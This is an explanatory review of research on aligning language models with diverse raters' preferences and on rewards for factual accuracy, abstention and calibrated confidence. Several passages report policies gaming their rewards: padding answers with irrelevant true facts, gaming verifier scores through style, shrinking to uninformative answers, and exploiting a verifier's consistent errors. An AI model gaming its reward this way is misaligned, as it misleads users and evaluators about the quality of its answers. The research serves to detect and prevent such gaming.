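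The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, then collected a data set called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt had a single rater. The overlap shows how people disagree on the same question, and some of the proposals for combining ratings depend on that information.

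### Other ways to combine ratings

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the developer state openly whose judgement counts. Their system has four steps:

1. The developer starts from a data set that records who gave each label and some of that person's characteristics.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new text, much as a film service predicts how a subscriber would rate a film.
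3. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
4. For each new text, the system draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their labels and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries gave non-white raters 2.9 times the share they had in the original data and changed 14% of the classifications, though this doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The system also predicted individual raters' labels more accurately than a standard model, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05. The system is a classifier, but a developer could use a jury's verdict as the reward in preference training.

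Another approach is to predict the whole distribution of ratings, such as that 40% of raters would call a comment toxic. A reward model built this way returns a spread of scores for each answer, and the developer decides how to turn the spread into a reward, for instance by penalizing any answer that a fifth of raters would strongly dislike. Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. The 10% of raters who find a joke offensive could be scattered across the population, or could be nearly everyone the joke is about.

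MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, protects the group that fares worst. It first sorts raters into groups by their choices, without using demographic labels. The algorithm fits several reward models, works out which one best explains each rater's comparisons, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the policy to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

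In the 70/30 example, this rule produces A and B equally often if the two groups' scores are on a common scale. Reward scores have no natural zero, however, so the developer could add 3 to all the second group's scores without changing the preferences they represent. That group would then never count as the worst off, and the policy would follow the first group alone. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups, because this can't be determined from the raters' comparisons. The rule also gives a group of 1% the same protection as one of 40%, whatever its members prefer. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to mix preferences with less computation, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

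*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small set of reward models whose votes split the way people's preferences do. If 66% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 66% of the total weight should score A higher. The set is perfectly calibrated when this holds for every pair of answers. To build it, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the share of raters who chose each answer. They then train the next on the errors that remain, adjust the weights and repeat. The method needs several raters for each comparison but no information about who they are.

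The developer can then train a separate policy with each reward model, and either show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights. In the 70/30 example, picking at random would give B about a third of the time.

On four data sets, two to four reward models together matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. In the example, such a single model has a squared error of 0.34², or 0.116, while two models weighted 66 to 34 have no error. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can also predict a 66% preference correctly. The later training removes the minority's answer, so the real advantage would come from separate policies, which Halpern and colleagues did not train.

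Group conditioning either gives a model the user's group as an input or uses a separate model for each group. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested separate models for different countries. They took the responses of 100 people in each of 20 countries from a survey of values. Language models turned these responses into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers then used DPO to tune a version of a small Llama model for each of five countries.

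They compared the results with an independent study of managers' values in each country, which covers nine dimensions such as attitudes to hierarchy. Tuning reduced the average distance from the national profile by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Simply telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6%. In blind tests in India, Brazil and Japan, evaluators judged the tuned model's reply more typical of their country's values 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

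Even so, the tuned models remained very similar to one another and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Models that Agarwal and colleagues trained to imitate the preferred replies, without using comparisons, kept 30%. Preference training seems to cause part of the loss of variation, even when each model learns from a single country.

### What a majority vote discards

Ali and colleagues ran the most useful test of these ideas on trained language models. They compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity and measured how much each reduced the tuned models' toxicity.

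| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Take one rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating beat a majority vote by 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all. This supports recording how strongly people felt and how divided they were, and it is evidence against averaging being the main problem, at least for toxicity. The last row is weak evidence because raters agreed fully on only about 15% of the answers, so the poor result may reflect a lack of data. Finer rating scales also helped. Models trained on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for a yes-or-no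 scale that left out neutral ratings.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined where raters disagree in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and for 43% of these they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Raters who disagreed often highlighted the same words as the reason for their label, which suggests that they drew the line in different places and had not misread the post.

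Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the split between labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three classified at least 80% of undisputed posts correctly, but only 55–58% of disputed ones. When the majority-trained classifier was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier that modelled individual raters.

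The researchers conclude that developers have to address the problem earlier, by changing how they collect labels. The accuracy figures don't prove this, because the researchers treated the majority's label as correct, so a classifier that faithfully reproduced a minority's view would count as wrong. The classifier with separate outputs also averaged them before answering, which may have removed the minority views it had learned. The finding about confidence is more informative, but it comes entirely from one data set and one family of models. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that it extends to preference training.

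Asking raters to pick the best answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable. One question was about the year of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged that prompt.

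That figure is less striking than it sounds because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study therefore doesn't show that particular groups agree on particular alternatives. It does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a comparison between two answers cannot record.

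### One model cannot satisfy everyone

Combining ratings may not be enough, whatever the method. When American participants in PRISM saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

Developers don't need to settle some of this conflict for everyone if a model can respond to what each user asks for, such as a humorous or blunt reply. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. They also often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should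 do on request.

Participants also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. A model can vary how it supports a claim, but developers shouldn't preserve disagreement about whether the claim is true. If a third of raters believe a myth, a perfectly calibrated set of reward models will give the myth a third of its weight. Ratings of factual claims are evidence, in Coyne's sense, and developers should check them.

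### Some ratings may not be preferences

All these methods assume that disagreement reflects what people think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

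Some of these differences may not be rater errors. PRISM participants rated opening answers side by side, so the same greeting could look good next to some answers and poor next to others. Side-by-side comparison cannot explain a second case, from a data set in which people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100, then gave a reworded version of the same request a 0. Less consistent raters there also tended to see less harm. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, so the errors don't simply cancel out.

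Methods that preserve disagreement are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose everyone prefers A, but a fifth of the ratings are random. B then receives 10% of the votes, and a calibrated set of reward models represents those votes as a minority preference. Developers can test for this by showing raters some items twice and checking whether those who disagree with the majority do so consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so screening raters by those traits won't work. They did not establish whether removing inconsistent ratings produces better reward models.

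### Varied raters can share a stereotype

Recruiting new raters can correct a bias only if they don't share it. Suppose 60% of every group prefers a story in which the nurse is a woman. Any mix of those groups gives a pooled preference of 60%, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the nurse as a woman about 58 times as often as a man. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't help, because no group is worse off than another. In the data from Ali and colleagues, men and women differed in how much stereotyping they saw, but there was no significant difference by ethnicity, politics or age in the regression.

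One response is to recruit raters who are harmed by a stereotype, as Muhumuza and colleagues recommend for hate speech. They warn that this exposes those raters to repeated abuse and requires consent, fair pay and psychological support. Even well-chosen raters see one answer at a time. A single story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, and the bias is visible only across hundreds of stories. Developers therefore also need to measure the overall pattern and set a target for it, because no method of combining individual ratings can do either.

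### Conditioning on groups can itself stereotype

Tuning a separate model for each group can repeat the original problem within each group. In the 70/30 example, a model trained only on the second group's ratings learns a 90% preference for B. At β = 0.1, its optimal policy gives B about 3.5 billion times as often as A, even though one in ten of the group's choices favoured A.

Real groups are far less uniform than the ones in this example. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political outlook was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of how they will judge a particular answer.

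Data that accurately represent a group's views can also include its prejudices. Where survey respondents said that men have a stronger claim to jobs than women, the PLURAL data contain replies that defend that view. The tuned models barely moved towards national attitudes on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change. Developers have to decide whether this limit is worth keeping or is a failure to represent a country's views.

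The risk is smaller if users choose a style or perspective themselves than if a model infers one from their nationality. A Brazilian user who wants a religious reply to a bereavement can ask for one, and other Brazilian users should not be given one because of a national average. Calibrated reward models also avoid assigning people to groups, but if a developer picks among the resulting policies at random, users will sometimes get the wrong one.

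## Rewards that check claims against sources

Some claims, such as the year a treaty took effect, have the same correct answer for every user, whereas the best reply to someone who is grieving depends on the person. For such factual claims, a developer can have a program check the model's answer against documents instead of asking raters which answer they prefer. The result can replace the score learned from human preferences or be added to the reward as another term.

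Raters often miss errors in confident answers, and careful checking is slow and expensive. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of $4 for a person to verify one long answer. Their training run used about 4,000 prompts with four answers to each, so human checks would have cost about $64,000 and delayed training. Their automatic checker took less than five seconds per answer.

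A language model that grades overall quality is simpler to set up, but it can share the raters' weakness. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to score well with such a judge, and the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

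### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so most checkers first break them into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information. FActScore, published in 2023, does this for biographies. VeriScore, published in 2024, covers other subjects too. It extracts only claims that a source could confirm, searches the web for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026).

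Given the sentence "Marie Curie, an inspiration to generations, was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes," a checker of this kind would ignore the remark about inspiration and extract three claims. Sources support her place and year of birth but not the third claim, because she won two Nobel Prizes. The sentence's factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total, is therefore 2/3.

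Precision alone favours short answers, so VeriScore also calculates a form of recall. It divides the number of supported claims by K, the number expected in a full answer, and caps the result at 1. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 20, an answer with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.6.

These scores are useful but rough. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team independently labelled 300 claims. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the researchers agreed on 78%. Where the researchers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so it often marks true claims as unsupported. The source of evidence matters even more. When the team checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about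 20 points for methods that write long answers.

### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

The earliest of these methods kept preference training but replaced human raters with FActScore, an automated measure of factual accuracy. In 2023, Tian and colleagues generated several answers to the same question, ranked them by FActScore, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

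FLAME, a 2024 method, also changed the example answers a model is trained on before it learns from comparisons. For factual questions, it used the model's own answers instead of human-written ones, because training a model to imitate facts it does not know can teach it to make things up. It then ranked answers to factual questions by precision, and answers to other requests by how well they followed the instruction.

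FLAME's developers reported a precision of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for standard training. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both versions with the same 70-billion-parameter model and found a smaller gain, from 51.6% to 54.2%. They could not reproduce the claim that FLAME's answers were no less helpful. An automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, against a published figure of 51.2%. FLAME's developers never released the original reward models, and the substitutes Amatya and colleagues used may account for part of that difference.

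Ranked pairs also tend to teach models to be brief, because removing doubtful details often makes an answer more accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs of similar length. DPO then raised the average precision of a small Llama model from 45.0% to 67.8%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 37.8% of the time. Developers also collect the pairs only once, so the pairs do not contain the new mistakes that the model makes as it changes.

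### A continuous score during training

Online reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated pairs by scoring answers that the current model has just written. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, made VeriScore fast enough for this and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model judges the answer to be better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

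The researchers added the third term to counter reward gaming. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate, but very little of it was about Wildes.

The table shows how the results changed with the weights. The figures are averages over six tests, and the last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

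| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

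The model with the highest precision wrote the answers that the judge ranked lowest, because it had padded them with true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a point or two but made the answers better overall than the original model's. This is good evidence for combining a factual score with a measure of quality instead of using the factual score alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a factual checklist with a preference reward model and a length penalty.

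All of these measurements are automatic. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy simply learned one checker's quirks, but they could not afford to have people verify the results.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a reward for the final answer gives every sentence of that working the same credit. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed checking each sentence separately. A verifier compares the sentence with passages from a source such as Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for a correct final answer.

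The method then adjusts the credit that each sentence in the answer receives. An answer's advantage, A, is its reward relative to the other answers in its group. Words in a supported sentence receive +|A|, words in a contradicted sentence receive −|A|, and all other words receive A as usual. If a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, the words in a contradicted sentence receive −1.73, so training makes that sentence less likely while reinforcing the rest of the answer.

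Li and Ng trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with passages attached. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Ordinary training on the mathematics problems could explain much of the mathematics gain. Another model received the same factual scores in its reward but spread the credit evenly, so comparing against it isolates the effect of sentence-level credit. Sentence-level credit did better on both a hallucination test and a mathematics test.

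A sentence that the passages don't address still receives the answer's overall credit, so training can still reinforce a false step. A supported sentence also gains credit even if it doesn't contribute to the argument. *FARCA* (2026), a later method of this type, weights each fact's score by its estimated reliability.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues score the whole answer at once and give no partial credit. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, works as follows:

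1. Before training, the researchers select real users' prompts whose existing answers, written by OpenAI models, contain checkable facts. They search Google with each existing answer and store up to ten web pages. If they find fewer than three, they drop the prompt.
2. During training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. For each answer, a keyword search retrieves the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
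3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages in a single pass and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
5. GRPO updates the policy from these scores, with a KL penalty.
6. Training stops if the score on any of ten tests of general ability falls by more than 10%.

Checking all the claims in a single pass is two to four times as fast as checking them one by one. Human preferences still influence the model, because Qwen3 had already been through its developer's full training and the KL penalty preserves much of what it learned there.

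The table compares the two kinds of reward using a hypothetical answer with ten claims, one of them false, and a verifier that makes no mistakes. The middle column uses only the first term of the continuous reward, F / (T + 1).

| Answer | Continuous | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Nine true claims, one false | 0.82 | 0 |
| The same, with the false claim deleted | 0.90 | 1 |
| The same, with the false claim corrected | 0.91 | 1 |
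| The false claim kept, ten true but irrelevant claims added | 0.90 | 0 |
| One true claim and nothing else | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ten false claims | 0 | 0 |

The continuous reward increases about as much when the policy pads an answer as when it removes the error. Padding doesn't increase the binary reward, but that reward gives a single safe claim the same score as a full and correct answer. It also gives an answer with one mistake the same score as an answer with ten, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every answer in the group contains an error.

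The binary reward might also do less damage to other skills. Every flawless answer earns the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps these answers in their original proportions, which preserves their mix of styles and levels of detail. The continuous reward changes those proportions. An answer with ten true claims scores 0.909 and one with nine scores 0.900, and at β = 0.001 that small gap raises the optimal policy's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by a factor of about 8,900.

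Short answers can still become more common under the binary reward because they are more often flawless. Suppose a model gives one-claim answers 10% of the time and thirty-claim answers otherwise, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true. Only about 4% of the long answers are flawless, so short answers make up 70% of the flawless ones.

Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this kind of shrinkage when the KL penalty was weak. With a β of 0.001, one model learned to write very brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main runs used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the right setting probably depends on the model.

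### What the binary reward achieved

The first column of results below shows the average share of claims that were wrong in two tests of long answers, Biography and WildHallucinations. The second shows the average share of all questions answered wrongly in two tests of short answers, PopQA and GPQA, when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how people would rate answers to general requests.

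| Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Continuous reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the binary reward cut the rate of wrong claims in long answers by 39.3% in relative terms. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under the continuous reward, and its average over all ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 to 62.2.

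The biographies became much shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstention, which scores 1 because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had not lost knowledge.

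The comparison probably overstates the binary reward's advantage over the continuous one. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their continuous reward as VeriScore and do not mention a relevance term, which kept answer quality up in the Meta experiments. The continuous model also lost far more than 10% on AlpacaEval, so the stopping rule does not seem to have limited its loss as it did the binary model's. The two rewards differ by only about three points in accuracy on long answers, and the binary reward has clearer advantages on short questions and in general quality.

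The researchers also tried converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, scoring the share of claims that the passages did not contradict, and having the same verifier rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy learned to game each of these scores through either style or less relevant facts. A binary score is therefore not enough by itself, and the benefit seems to come from combining it with a check of the whole answer.

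### When the documents are silent or wrong

The binary reward checks only for contradictions with the stored pages, so an invented claim passes if the pages do not cover it. VeriScore instead counts a claim as false when its search finds no support, even if the claim is true. The developer has to choose between accepting invented claims about obscure subjects and rejecting true ones.

The cache makes gaps more likely. Chen, Asai and colleagues found its pages by searching with an earlier model's answer, so they cover what that answer discussed. If the new policy mentions a different event in a person's life, the cache may contain nothing to check it against. Their results suggest that the policy did not exploit these gaps much, because the final evaluation of long answers required evidence to support each claim and the error rate still fell sharply. But both tests used subjects that have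 documents available, so the results are weak evidence about subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off test, because the policy receives its scores thousands of times. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that wrongly accepted answers create a greater risk of gaming than wrongly rejected ones, since they show the policy how to earn the full reward without being correct. The policy can learn this from the scores without seeing the verifier's code. For example, if a verifier tends to accept any claim that names a university, the policy may learn to name universities.

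Wrongly rejecting true claims also does harm, especially under an all-or-nothing reward, where one flagged claim fails the whole answer. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a flawless answer fails 2% of the time if it contains one claim and 45% of the time if it contains thirty. This is another way the reward can favor short answers. Some researchers have found that training still works with a noisy verifier, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds that this depends on how finely the reward is graded and how robust the training algorithm is. Consistent errors are a greater problem than random ones, which partly cancel out, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

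The documents can also be slanted. If the earlier model's answer took one side of a political dispute, a search based on it will tend to return pages that agree with it. A new answer that describes the other side fairly might then contradict those pages and score 0. None of the ten tests of general ability measures political slant or social bias, so the published results don't show whether this happens.

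### Attempts to repeat the results

Independent tests in 2026 found much smaller gains. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five factuality methods, including FLAME and the Meta team's continuous reward, and compared them on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None clearly beat the same model without factuality training. The continuous reward raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the Meta team had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

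This is weak evidence against the continuous reward, because the reproduction ran for only 11% of the published number of steps and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The reproduction does support the worry about padding. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one. But other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher rates, so the reward may not have caused the padding in this short run. The study did not test the binary reward.

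Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Only Say What You Know*. They retrained models with both the binary and the continuous reward as baselines for their own method. The table gives the average share of supported claims across five tests of long answers.

| Model | Before training | Continuous | Binary | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 70.8% |
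| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 70.4% |

The results differ most on biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct claims from 23.8% to 54.2%. In Luo and colleagues' retrained version, the share fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams used different prompts and different models to score the claims, and Luo and colleagues had no incentive to tune a competing method carefully. Still, differences in scoring alone are unlikely to turn a 30-point gain into a small loss. The original result may depend heavily on the training prompts or on settings such as the KL penalty.

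On the Llama model in these tests, both rewards raised VeriScore's measure of recall from 68% to about 81% and left precision almost unchanged, so the answers contained more true information with a similar proportion of errors. The largest model in any of these experiments with online factual rewards has 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models know more, so they would give flawless answers more often and the binary reward would have more answers to reinforce, but these experiments do not test that.

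Luo and colleagues' own method uses fact-checking to teach a model which parts of its reasoning are reliable. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften claims that depend on unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer, so it needs no documents in use. On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision by more than ten points but lowered recall from 79% to 73%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the model states its confidence in each claim and a filter keeps or removes claims based on those figures.

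## Rewards that make admitting ignorance worthwhile

On short questions, the binary retrieval-augmented reward worked mainly by teaching models to say "I don't know". A developer who has the right answers can reward that behaviour without searching documents.

The usual right-or-wrong reward gives a model no more for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer. A guess is sometimes right and carries no extra penalty, so training favours guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives developers use would produce errors even if the training text contained none. The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers.

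### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns it on average

q − L × (1 − q).

A guess has an expected score above zero only if the model's confidence, q, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 requires confidence above 50%, and a penalty of 3 requires confidence above 75%.

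A model might answer 50 out of 100 questions with 95% accuracy but only be able to guess at the other 50, with 20% accuracy. If it answers everything, it averages 57.5 right answers and 42.5 wrong ones. If it abstains on those 50 guesses, it averages 47.5 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones.

| Penalty L | Confidence needed | Score for answering all 100 | Score for answering only the first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
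| 0 | 0% | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −70 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −325 | 25 |

Right-or-wrong scoring prefers the policy with 42.5 errors to the one with 2.5, and a penalty of 1 reverses that.

The model must also tell the two halves apart. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, notes that the incentive does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that estimated a 57.5% chance of being right on every question would answer all 100 at a penalty of 1 and none at a penalty of 3.

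### Three scores instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results, as shares of all questions, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a test of factual questions, where the model could consult retrieved documents.

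| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave half as many wrong answers as the other trained model, while its share of right answers was less than four percentage points lower. Without documents, training with this reward cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. The model's abstentions were also largely appropriate. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, whereas some models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

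Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2. As r rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. The researchers conclude that 0 is best, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same formula as the three-way reward. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores highest, by about two points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which balance between answering and abstaining users need.

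A small change in the reward can also have a very large effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
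|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, and Qwen got 67.5%. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the required confidence passed its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above every threshold, and its abstention rate rose more gradually. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are rough, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise.

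On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reward, and the trained model answered everything. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. The fine-tuned version got 35% right and 26% wrong, so it lost almost four right answers for each wrong one it avoided.

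### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-way reward teaches a model whether to answer at one fixed threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer along with its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

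If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it states 20%, and loses 0.52 if it states 95%.

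Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true confidence gives the best expected score. Many plausible rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence c and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), a model that was 60% sure would do best to claim 100%.

Some proper rules also fail when a developer adds them to a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score makes honesty optimal on its own, but its penalties have no upper limit. Under the combined reward, a model that is 50% sure of its answer and says so averages −0.19, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem.

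They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other tests, the base model's calibration error was 0.40. Right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46, making the model slightly more overconfident on new subjects, while training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large, equivalent to claiming 80% confidence in answers that are right 59% of the time.

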